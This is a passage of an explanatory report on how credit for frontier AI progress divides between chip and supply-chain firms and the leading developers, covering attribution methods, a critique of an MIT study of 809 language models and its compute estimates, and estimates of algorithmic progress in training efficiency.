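# How much of frontier AI progress is due to chips, tools and supply chains, and how much to the leading developers

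## Developers, suppliers and what it means to give each a share

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A few lead developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and usually get the credit when a new model does something the last one could not. They buy much of what they use from suppliers. One Dutch company builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company makes nearly all AI chips, and three firms make the fast memory that sits beside those chips. An indirect input is anything a frontier model depends on that people outside the training team make, such as a chip, a power line or a purchased dataset.

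Researchers have long asked how much AI progress comes from developers' own methods and how much from chips, tools and supply chains. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) asked how hardware and software progress were related and whether the relation could be quantified. He had one estimate, from Katja Grace's 2013 analysis of several areas of computing, that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. That would put hardware's share of the combined gain between half and two thirds. Researchers now have far more data, but any such figure still depends on who counts as a supplier and on what "due to" means when neither the chips nor the methods would produce a model alone.

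### From lithography machine to model

An AI chip begins as a disc of silicon, called a wafer, on which a lithography machine prints circuit patterns with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds EUV machines, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). ASML sells them to chip factories, known as fabs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all AI chips in its fabs, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication.

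The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of ordinary memory chips placed right next to the processor, is the most expensive component of the finished product. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all of it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how concentrated each step of the chain is, the economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026) puts the largest supplier's market share at about 57 percent. The processor and memory then go through advanced packaging. Epoch AI describes TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), as placing the two side by side on a thin slice of silicon that connects them. TSMC does roughly 90 percent of advanced packaging too.

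Most of the firms that design AI chips own no fabs. Nvidia is the largest designer. According to Epoch AI, it had sold about half of all AI chips by late 2025, and its chips made up over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also design their own. Akimitsu credits a single firm with 86 percent of AI accelerators, well above either of Epoch's figures. The gap may arise because the two sources count different things. Google and Amazon build chips mainly for their own data centres, so a count of open-market sales would miss most of them.

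Contract manufacturers build the chips into boards and servers. Nvidia lists Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among its contractors in its 2026 annual report, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The servers go into data centres, where chips are the most expensive item, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 percent of the cloud infrastructure market. Supplying electricity is the only physical step that no firm dominates, and many utilities and generators do it. A new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid.

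A layer of software sits between the hardware and the model. The best-known part is CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary system for programming its chips. *Nvidia's Rivals Are Coming for Its Crown*, an article on the investors' site Barchart, expresses a common opinion when it calls CUDA the main reason for the demand for Nvidia's products. Developers also use free frameworks such as PyTorch, which began at Meta. The developer's staff build on all this when they choose the model's architecture, assemble the training data, run the training and correct what goes wrong.

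Akimitsu thinks concentration in AI is more worrying earlier in the supply chain than at that last step, where public debate tends to focus. He uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is calculated by squaring each firm's market share, summing the squares and multiplying by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, cloud infrastructure 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. The figure for models is rough because it comes from traffic on one platform, OpenRouter, but the differences between steps are large enough that even a large error there would not change the overall pattern. The index measures how few firms share a market, which is a fair guide to how hard a supplier would be to replace at steps where customers have no substitute. It does not measure how much of the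 recent improvement came from that supplier, since EUV lithography would still score 10,000 if ASML's machines had not changed in ten years.

The steps in the supply chain also overlap. Google designs its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) with the chip company Broadcom, has TSMC make them, installs them in its own data centres and trains its Gemini models on them. Broadcom requests the capacity from TSMC, as Maruccia reports in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*. The TPU counts as the developer's own work if "developer" means the whole company, but as an indirect input if it means only the team that trains the model. Nvidia, a chip supplier, also trains and releases its own family of models, Nemotron. Further up the chain, Nvidia unveiled its own memory design in August 2026 and reportedly asked the three memory makers to have TSMC produce the bottom layer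 of each stack, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'No permanent friends'*. Any share that an estimate gives to "memory" or "design" therefore depends on a division of work that the firms keep changing.

### Training compute and effective compute

Researchers compare inputs as different as a factory and a research idea by converting both into amounts of computation. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second complete about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

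Better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and the compute efficiency gain is the factor by which they reduce it. Suppose an older method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score on a test and a newer one needs 10^24. The gain is then 10. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a developer that uses 10^24 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP, measured in the old method's terms. This is convenient because it expresses progress as a product of two factors. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* describes effective compute this way, then lists what can go wrong with the idea.

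The measured reduction in compute from better methods depends on the test and on the score that researchers pick as the target. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites work by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) in which the time it took for the required compute to halve differed about tenfold between performance levels. The result also depends on whether researchers ask how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match a 2024 model, or how much less the methods of 2024 would need to match a 2020 model. The two answers are the same only if the gain is constant at every scale, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Epoch AI warns that the gain may not be constant, because some methods reduce the compute needed by more when a developer uses more compute. In that case, part of the gain credited to better methods appears only because developers bought more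 chips.

Dividing progress into training compute and efficiency is at best a first step towards dividing it between suppliers and developers. A developer that raises money and rents twice as many chips doubles its training compute without any supplier having improved anything. Suppliers also contribute to the efficiency gain, because it includes better training data, some of which developers buy. Epoch's post mentions Surge AI, a data vendor with more than a billion dollars in revenue, whose product is an indirect input by any reasonable definition.

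### Four measures, one example

In the simplest case, output is chips multiplied by know-how, and both start at 1. If chips rise 100-fold and know-how 10-fold, output goes from 1 to 1,000, a rise of 999. How much of that rise is due to chips?

One way to divide the credit is to introduce the changes one at a time. If the chips come first, they raise output from 1 to 100, adding 99, or about 10 percent of the total rise, and know-how adds the remaining 900. If know-how comes first, it adds only 9, and the chips then raise output from 10 to 1,000, which is 99 percent of the rise. Whichever input comes last has a larger share because it multiplies the gains already made. In reality both grew together, so there is no historical order to follow.

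An input's Shapley share is the average amount it adds across all possible orders of improvement. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. Here there are two orders, in which chips add 99 and 990, so their share is the average, 544.5, or 54.5 percent of 999. The method works for any number of inputs but becomes demanding as inputs are added. The real supply chain has ten or so steps, which gives over three million orders. The calculation would also require the output for each of 1,024 combinations of improved and unimproved inputs, nearly all of which never existed.

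The log share relies on logarithms turning multiplication into addition. The 100-fold rise in chips is two tenfold steps and the 10-fold rise in know-how is one, so chips account for two steps out of three, or 67 percent. Order no longer matters, because chips contribute two steps whether they come first or last. The Shapley method gives the same share when applied to the logarithm of output, but can give a very different one when applied to output itself. If chips had risen 10,000-fold and know-how 100-fold, the log share of chips would still be 67 percent, but the Shapley share of output would fall to 50.5 percent. When both factors are very large, whichever comes last gets almost all the credit and whichever comes first gets almost none, so each averages about half. A Shapley share near 50 percent may therefore reflect the arithmetic more than the inputs.

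Counterfactual loss is the share of the final output that would be lost without one of the inputs. Without the better chips, output would be 10 instead of 1,000, a loss of 99 percent. Without the better know-how, it would be 100, a loss of 90 percent. The two losses add up to 189 percent because most of the output depended on both inputs. Both figures are too high, though, since people adapt. A developer who could not get the new chips would buy more of the old ones. If that increased computing power 20-fold instead of 100-fold, output would be 200, a loss of 80 percent. Counterfactual loss is properly defined as the loss after everyone has adapted as well as they can, which makes it the hardest of the measures to estimate.

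Cost share is the easiest to calculate because it comes straight from the accounts. It is an input's price times the quantity used, divided by total cost, so it doesn't depend on the growth figures in the example. Epoch AI found that chips and the computing time to run them took 54 to 62 percent of spending at leading AI companies that gave a breakdown. As Akimitsu explains, cost share gives the effect of a small change in price. If chips are 60 percent of cost, a 1 percent rise in their price adds about 0.6 percent to the total. Cost share does not give the effect of running out of an input, because even a part that costs very little can stop production when it is missing.

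| Measure | Chips | Know-how | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips introduced first | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Chips introduced last | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Shapley share | 54.5% | 45.5% | 100% |
| Log share | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Counterfactual loss, nobody adapts | 99% | 90% | 189% |
| Cost share, if chips take $60 of every $100 | 60% | 40% | 100% |

### Whether there is a true division

Some philosophers and scientists would say that a table like this one tries to answer a bad question. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) used the example of two men building a wall. When both men are laying bricks, the number each has laid is a fair measure of his contribution. When one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick makes no sense as a way to divide the credit. For the same reason,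 Lewontin argued, nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment, because causes that interact don't contribute separate amounts. The same objection plainly applies to chips and know-how, since their effects multiply.

Geneticists avoided this problem by asking what share of the differences between individuals went with differences in genes, instead of what made one individual tall. Lewontin replied that this is a different question, and that its answer holds only for the population studied. If everyone in a population carries the same genes, genes explain none of the variation in height, however much they matter to it. Similarly, if every AI lab trained on equal numbers of the same chip, chips would explain none of the differences between the labs' models, even though no lab could do without them. Lewontin added that such a share can't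 guide intervention, since a trait can be entirely heritable in a given population and yet change completely with a simple change in the environment.

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the contrast with physics in his 1988 paper *Apportioning causal responsibility*. It makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. No comparable law gives the amount of AI progress that chips would have produced by themselves.

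Lewontin allowed one exception, for effects that simply add up, so that a change in one cause makes the same difference whatever the level of the other. The log share relies on this exception. If output is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and dividing that sum is sound. But the shares are then of the number of tenfold steps, not of output itself. The exception also fails when gains depend on scale. Suppose output rises 1,000-fold in total, and the new know-how multiplies it by 2 with the old chips and by 10 with the new ones. Know-how then accounts for 10 percent of the tenfold steps if it comes first and 33 percent if it comes last, so the shares depend on the order even when logarithms are used.

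The philosopher Robert Northcott replies to the objection in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008). He agrees with much of Lewontin's criticism but argues that a cause's strength can still be measured in individual cases. He defines it as the level of the effect with the cause as it is, minus the level with the cause at some stated alternative, with everything else held fixed. Suppose output is know-how multiplied by chips. With know-how at 10, raising chips from 1 to 100 adds 990 units of output, and raising them from 50 to 100 adds 500. With know-how at 1, raising chips from 1 to 100 adds only 99. Each of these numbers is definite, but none is *the* contribution of chips, and Northcott holds that the same is true of causes in general. He suggests that interacting causes seem impossible to separate because we compare each with its total absence. A plant cannot exist without genes or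 without an environment, so that comparison gives both full credit.

This seems the better position. Lewontin and Sober are right that chips have no true share of AI progress to discover, but the measures are still meaningful. Each is the answer to a specific question, and problems arise when people use it in an argument about a different one.

The log share is the natural tool for forecasting how the pace of progress would change if one input grew more slowly. Suppose the three tenfold steps in the example took six years. If over the next six years chips give only one tenfold step instead of two, while know-how gives one as before, output will rise 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The weak point is the assumption that know-how would keep growing at the same rate. Brundage noted that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments in a given time, so a slowdown in chips would probably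 slow the growth of know-how too. The log share of chips would then understate how much progress depends on them.

A regulator choosing between actions needs to know the counterfactual loss from each. Northcott describes a farmer with a similar choice, who can buy either better fertiliser or a better breed of plant. In one pair of options, fertiliser adds 7.5 units of height and breed adds 2.5; in another, fertiliser adds 3 and breed adds 5. Knowing which factor matters more in general would not help the farmer, and past growth shares would not help the regulator. In the chips and know-how example, chips account for twice as many tenfold steps as know-how, yet halving either would halve output. The regulator has to estimate how much a particular restriction would still constrain developers after they had found ways around it, and also whether anyone could enforce it. Restrictions on chips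 look easier to enforce because there are few fabs to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number at fewer than 20.

Someone assigning responsibility for a benefit or harm usually wants shares that add up to the whole and do not depend on who happened to come last. The Shapley share has both properties, but it is disputed whether any causal share can justify a share of responsibility. In law, Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examined whether courts could apportion liability by comparing causes, starting with the several things that "a more important cause" can mean. In moral philosophy, *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) proposes basing partial responsibility on partial causal contribution. Most people would also want to consider what each party knew and could have chosen, and suppliers differ a good deal on that count. Epoch AI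 estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (by value) and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic chips. A firm that makes high-bandwidth memory therefore knows that nearly all of it is for AI, whereas ASML's machines are used mostly to make chips for other purposes.

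## A study of 809 language models: scale, shared methods and developer skill

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much of the progress in language models came from training compute and how much from technique. They found that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Only part of that share can be credited to suppliers, because training compute also grows when a developer spends more. The figure is also uncertain, because it depends on a particular way of counting and on an outsider's guess about one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

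### From test scores to compute factors

The 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models that the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. The researchers added proprietary models from other sources. They compared the models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and adjusted the scores so that random guessing earns zero. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute these models use to answer.

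The study calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Many of the models are adaptations of others, with 770 models on the leaderboard derived from 211 base models. A small firm's adaptation of a Meta model therefore appears in the data with Meta's token count.

A score cannot rise above 100 percent, so a straight line through scores would eventually fail. Mertens and colleagues used log-odds instead, the natural logarithm of the score divided by its distance from 100 percent. A score of 50 percent is 0 in log-odds, 30.2 percent is −0.84 and 84.6 percent is +1.70. They then fitted this equation:

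log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Tenfold more compute adds 0.789, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 percent. The period effect covers methods that the whole field shares and has one value for each of three periods. The developer effect, which the researchers call "secret sauce", measures how much better a company's models do than those of small developers with the same compute and release period. The model effect is the remainder, including luck, fine-tuning, specialisation and any error in the data.

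The study converts each effect into a compute factor, M = 10^(effect / 0.789), which is how many times more compute would have raised the score by the same amount. The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025, the last period, is 0.692 relative to the first, October 2022 to September 2023. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5. A developer using the methods of the first period would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model of the last. By the same formula, Microsoft's developer effect of 1.407 is a factor of about 60, and DeepSeek's 0.282 is a factor of 2.3. Among models from a single developer, those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

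The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so 7.5-fold works out at roughly 3.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects similar estimates, of about 3 to 4 times a year. The agreement may be partly luck, because the period effect had already reached 0.702 in the middle period and did not rise afterwards, which does not fit well with steady progress. The 7.5-fold figure also depends heavily on the sample. The same formula gives a factor of 2.2 for the 122 models from major developers, and 51 for the 61 of those that used the most compute. The factor of 51 is so high largely because extra compute raised the scores of these larger models more slowly, by 0.467 per tenfold increase, so it takes more compute to match a given improvement in method.

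### Which developers have an advantage

Microsoft's advantage over small developers is large compared with its standard error of 0.086. Google's is smaller, about sixfold, but also clear. The evidence is much weaker for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the best-known frontier developers. The estimated effect is 0.805 for OpenAI (standard error 0.692), 0.740 for Anthropic (0.663) and 0.890 for xAI (0.745). OpenAI's central estimate corresponds to a tenfold advantage, but a 95 percent interval runs from a fivefold disadvantage to about a 550-fold advantage, even if the compute coefficient is exactly right. The study therefore cannot establish that OpenAI was more efficient than a small developer.

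The ranking also changes with the sample. Microsoft comes out nearly six times as efficient as OpenAI across all 809 models, but OpenAI comes out about three times as efficient as Microsoft among the major developers' larger models. Skill at making small models may not transfer to large ones, in which case a single number per company would obscure differences in skill at making large models, which matter most for frontier progress.

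*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, 2025) gives some idea of what these developer and model effects contain. Using 92 open models, Liu found that adding design choices to size and token count improved predictions of performance by a relative 3 to 28 percent, depending on the task. The mix of training data was one of the choices that mattered, and models best balanced language and programming tasks when code made up 15 to 25 percent of the data. Other developers can copy a choice like that once it becomes known, so some of what looks like one company's secret may later become shared progress.

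### Three shares for compute

The study contains three different answers to the question of how much compute matters, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

Compute explains 32 percent of the *variation* in scores across all 809 models. Model effects account for 47 percent, and shared methods and developer effects for the rest. Mertens and colleagues calculated these shares by using the Shapley method to divide up the regression's fit to the scores. Among major developers, the share for compute rises to 45 percent. Such figures hold only for the group of models studied, a limitation Lewontin warned about.

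Compute accounts for 77 percent of the *level* of the best score in the first period, achieved by Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88 percent in the last, achieved by GPT-4.5. The headline figure of 80 to 90 percent comes from this calculation. The paper's abstract describes it as a share of "performance differences", and MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), the institute's announcement of the study, describes it as the share of frontier performance explained "by scale alone". But the share depends on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point. The published percentages are consistent with a starting point of about 10^18 FLOP, the compute of a tiny model. From there, compute adds 7.6 to GPT-4.5's log-odds and everything else adds about 1.0. Starting at 10^22 FLOP instead would make compute's share 81 percent for GPT-4.5 and only 52 percent for Llama 2 70B.

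Compute accounts for more than all of the *change* between those two models. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute contributed +2.9, shared methods +0.7 and the difference between the two developers +0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3. This breakdown is the most useful of the three for explaining what drove progress, because it starts from a real model and does not need an arbitrary zero. It is similar to the log share, except that one part is negative.

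The model term of −1.3 is suspect. Llama 2 70B did better than the equation predicts and GPT-4.5 did worse, and the two gaps add up to more than the contributions of shared methods and developer skill combined. OpenAI may have used its compute badly, but an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would produce the same result, because any excess in the compute term is subtracted from the model term.

### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

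The study puts GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10^27), a figure OpenAI has not published. The researchers relied on LifeArchitect.ai, a website run by Alan D. Thompson (not the Neil Thompson who co-wrote the study), and acknowledged that its numbers are very uncertain. Alan D. Thompson (2026) says he infers a model's size from prices, available hardware, private contacts and other clues. His listing of 2 trillion parameters means between 1 and 3 trillion, or as many as 4 trillion. He bases his token estimates on the parameter count, so an error in the parameter count can carry over into the token estimate and roughly double in logarithmic terms.

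He estimated that xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 each had 3 trillion parameters, and the company's chief executive later gave the same number. But he also bases his estimates on how much a model improves on tests, including MMLU-Pro. For the proprietary models, then, the study may be partly explaining MMLU-Pro scores with compute figures derived from those same scores.

Hardware evidence suggests a much lower figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 100,000 H100s running for three months at 40 percent of their maximum speed would deliver about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 6 × 10^26 with less precise arithmetic. Even the largest cluster in Epoch's range, running for the longest time at maximum speed and using the less precise arithmetic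 throughout, would have reached only about 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP.

The study's figure of 4 × 10^27 FLOP also looks odd beside those for other models. The largest estimate in Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP is 4.6 × 10^26, for Grok-3. *Models Table*, the public version of the LifeArchitect.ai data, now lists GPT-4.5 with 4.5 trillion parameters. A model of that size would need nearly 150 trillion training tokens to use 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than four times the highest count among the examples on Thompson's methodology page.

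Suppose the true figure was ten times lower, 10^26.6, which is near the middle of the range estimated from the hardware. The table shows the decomposition recalculated with that figure and with Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 (10^25.8), using the published coefficients.

| Contribution to the rise in log-odds | Study's figure, 10^27.6 | Ten times lower, 10^26.6 | Epoch AI's listed figure, 10^25.8 |
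|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.92 | +2.13 | +1.50 |
| Shared methods | +0.69 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Developer | +0.27 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Model effect | −1.34 | −0.55 | +0.08 |
| Total | +2.54 | +2.54 | +2.54 |
| Compute as a share of the total | 115% | 84% | 59% |

The model effect almost vanishes in the last column, but this doesn't show that Epoch's number is right. Epoch rates the number as low-precision and appears to have inferred it from test scores, and an estimate made that way will leave little for a model effect to explain. The middle column is more reliable because it is based on hardware. Compute accounts for most of the rise in that column, but not all of it.

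The compute coefficient is another reason for caution. The table uses 0.789, the average over all 809 models, most of which are small. The researchers found a coefficient of 0.467 among larger models from major developers, and at that value a rise in compute to 10^26.6 would contribute only about 1.3, half of the total.

The 5,000-fold growth in frontier compute that the study reports also depends on the starting point. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, within the study's first period, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 26 times as much as Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B is the best model of that period only because the comparison omits GPT-4. If GPT-4.5 was trained with 10^26.6 FLOP, compute grew about 19-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

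### The check without guessed figures

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.ai. With those models removed, the best model of the last period is DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with a score of 73.2 percent. They report contributions of +1.5 from compute, +0.7 from shared methods, −0.3 from the developer and −0.7 from the model effect, and conclude that scale is still the dominant source of progress at the frontier.

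These numbers contain a mistake. The parts add up to 1.2, but the paper gives a total of 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, and the scores imply a rise of 1.8. Recalculating the model effect from the main regression gives about −0.1 instead of −0.7, which would make the parts add up to 1.8. If −0.1 is correct, compute contributed 1.5 of the 1.8, and the paper's conclusion still holds.

A bigger problem is the study's estimate of DeepSeek V3's training compute, 10^25.8 FLOP. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it has many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token. The formula of 6 × parameters × tokens works for such a model only if we count just the parameters in use. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time, which gives about 10^24.5 FLOP. The study's higher figure is what the formula gives with all 685 billion parameters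 that *Models Table* lists. V3 is also absent from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

With the lower figure, compute contributes about 0.5 of the 1.8, or roughly a quarter, and better technique contributes most of the rest. This calculation changes the figure for only one model and keeps the same coefficients. Correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data would probably change the coefficients too, and would make DeepSeek look more efficient than the factor of 2.3 suggests. Still, the check shows that the result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, although it was meant to show that the result doesn't depend on guesses about secret models. DeepSeek came fairly close to GPT-4.5's score with less compute than its American rivals had.

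### Below the frontier

Technique looks far more important when measured by how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed score. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to pass 15 percent on MMLU-Pro was Google's Flan-UL2, at 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later passed it with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. If smaller developers are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold. Between Flan-UL2 and Minitron, the fall in compute lowered the score by 1.4 in log-odds, while shared methods raised it by 0.7 and the difference between the developers raised it by 0.8.

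Mertens and colleagues conclude that secret sauce matters less for leading at the frontier than for fitting existing capabilities into smaller, cheaper models. Part of that contrast comes from how they chose the models. Searching for the highest score tends to turn up models trained with a lot of compute, while searching for the least compute at a given score is bound to turn up efficient ones. Shared methods contribute the same 0.7 in both comparisons because the equation gives them the same effect at every scale. Their share is larger below the frontier only because compute did not grow there.

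The equation could be wrong to treat better methods as a simple multiplier on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this misdescribes progress so far, because the gains have been largest for developers who train at large scale. Mertens and colleagues tested for something similar by letting the compute coefficient change between periods. It was 0.160 higher in the last period, an increase of a quarter over its initial value, with a standard error of 0.193. They found no statistically significant shift, but with so large an error they could easily have missed a real one.

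Small models also depend on large ones in a way that the data do not capture. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of Nemotron-4 15B, a larger model of its own, and then training what was left to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. The figure of 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the distillation. Nvidia had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. If we count that too, Minitron used almost six times as much compute as Flan-UL2, instead of one-fiftieth as much.

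Counting all of the larger model's training compute toward Minitron would be too much, since Nvidia could use that model for other things and make several small ones from it. But some of it should count, because Minitron could not have been made without the larger model. The same is true of Microsoft's small Phi models, which were trained partly on text written by larger models. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models as a possible ingredient of "secret sauce". Some of what they measure as developer skill is therefore the effect of compute used earlier on a different model, and is not credited to chips.

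### Mathematics, and a second look at the same leaderboard

The researchers repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics questions. Compute made up 75 percent of the best model's score in the first period and 73 percent in the last, whereas its share grew on MMLU-Pro. Compared with MMLU-Pro, the gain from shared methods was larger (11-fold rather than 7.5-fold), developer effects mattered somewhat more, and the gap between a developer's most and least efficient models was wider (186-fold rather than 41-fold). Some developers had probably worked specifically on mathematics.

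Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result using a different method in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They took thousands of models from the same leaderboard, added about 2,000 that they tested themselves, and estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. On MMLU-Pro, a curve fitted to one period still held in the next to within 2 percentage points. On MATH Level 5, newer models kept beating the curve, so the best score attainable with a given amount of compute was rising.

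This supports one surprising feature of the MIT study, the lack of shared progress on MMLU-Pro after the middle period. It isn't independent confirmation, because much of the data is the same, but it suggests that the choice of test affects how much progress is attributed to technique. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from pre-training (the first and longest stage of training, on large amounts of text) already scored close to the limit on tests of knowledge. On mathematics and following instructions they fell well short of it, and the later stages of training made up the difference. MMLU-Pro leans towards knowledge, so a study that relies on it will tend to find that pre-training compute matters most.

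### What carries over to reasoning models

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 are reasoning models, which the study excludes. When Mertens and colleagues added back the ten they had removed, including OpenAI's o1, the shares of variation did not change, but progress at the frontier depended less on scale. Scale was still the largest factor.

Developers had also begun to divide their compute differently. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models used to receive about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, the stage that shapes a finished model's behaviour. New reasoning techniques made post-training much more productive, and Epoch roughly estimates that they let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In the study's terms, that gain is 0.79 in log-odds, slightly more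 than all the shared progress the study found between its first and last periods.

OpenAI used these techniques to make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, very likely with less training compute. In an equation that relates scores to training compute alone, this improvement would count as better technique. But a reasoning model also uses more compute to answer questions. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this extra compute is needed for every query, whereas training is done once. It also notes that researchers still disagree about how much of the improvement in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, the main post-training method for these models.

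The MIT study's percentages therefore should not be applied to current models. Its finding that efficiency varies enormously between models from the same developer probably still holds, since reasoning techniques gave developers one more thing to do well or badly. The basic relation between compute and scores probably holds too, if compute is defined more broadly. Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that post-training would soon use a large share of training compute, after which developers could improve it further only by increasing total training compute. If that is right, the reduction in training compute for GPT-5 was a one-time gain, and developers would soon need more chips again.

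## Where the gains in training efficiency came from

By one widely used estimate, better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard about 22,000-fold in roughly a decade. Later experiments suggest that most of this gain came from two changes that help more as developers use more chips, so it may depend on chips as well as on the work of researchers, many of them at leading developers. Better training data probably explains a good part of the rest of the gain, and developers buy some of that data from outside firms.

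### Estimates from published models

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) studied models that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. They fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication, which stands in for the quality of the algorithms. If a later model is more accurate than an earlier one trained with the same compute and number of images, they attribute the difference to better algorithms.

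Erdil and Besiroglu then used Shapley shares to estimate how much compute, algorithms and data each contributed to the improvement from one well-known model to another. Epoch AI summarises the result as roughly 45 percent from compute, 45 percent from algorithms and 10 percent from larger datasets. The shares vary a lot between pairs of models. Algorithms account for 71 percent of the improvement from AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, to ResNeXt-101, but only 25 percent of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L. Erdil and Besiroglu say their method also picks up improvements in software libraries such as Nvidia's cuDNN, so some of the credit for "algorithms" belongs to suppliers.

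*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over 2014 to 2023, this rate gives the 22,000-fold gain. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years.

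Better methods gave a 22,000-fold gain, or 4.3 tenfold steps, while compute grew a million-fold, or 6 steps. On a log scale, compute therefore accounts for 58 percent of the total and better methods for 42 percent. Later papers often quote the gain for 2012 to 2023 alongside seven tenfold steps of compute, which raises compute's share to 62 percent. The uncertainty in the halving time matters more than the choice of dates. If compute doubles every six months, as Ho and colleagues assumed, its share is 43 percent with the shortest halving time in their interval and 70 percent with the longest.

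Their Shapley shares for compute are higher, at 60 to 95 percent. "Compute" here includes the growth of datasets, which Erdil and Besiroglu counted separately. For example, larger models and datasets account for 93 percent of the predicted improvement between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. That figure is high partly because developers increased compute especially fast in those years.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold gain. They never observed a gain even half as large between two actual models, and they warned that some methods may help only at large scale. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, since both reduce the compute needed to reach the same loss.

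### How developers' choices can bias the estimate

The equation for language models treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that this assumption can make progress look faster or slower than it was. Developers have some idea how good their methods are when they decide how much compute to use, so skill and compute may be correlated.

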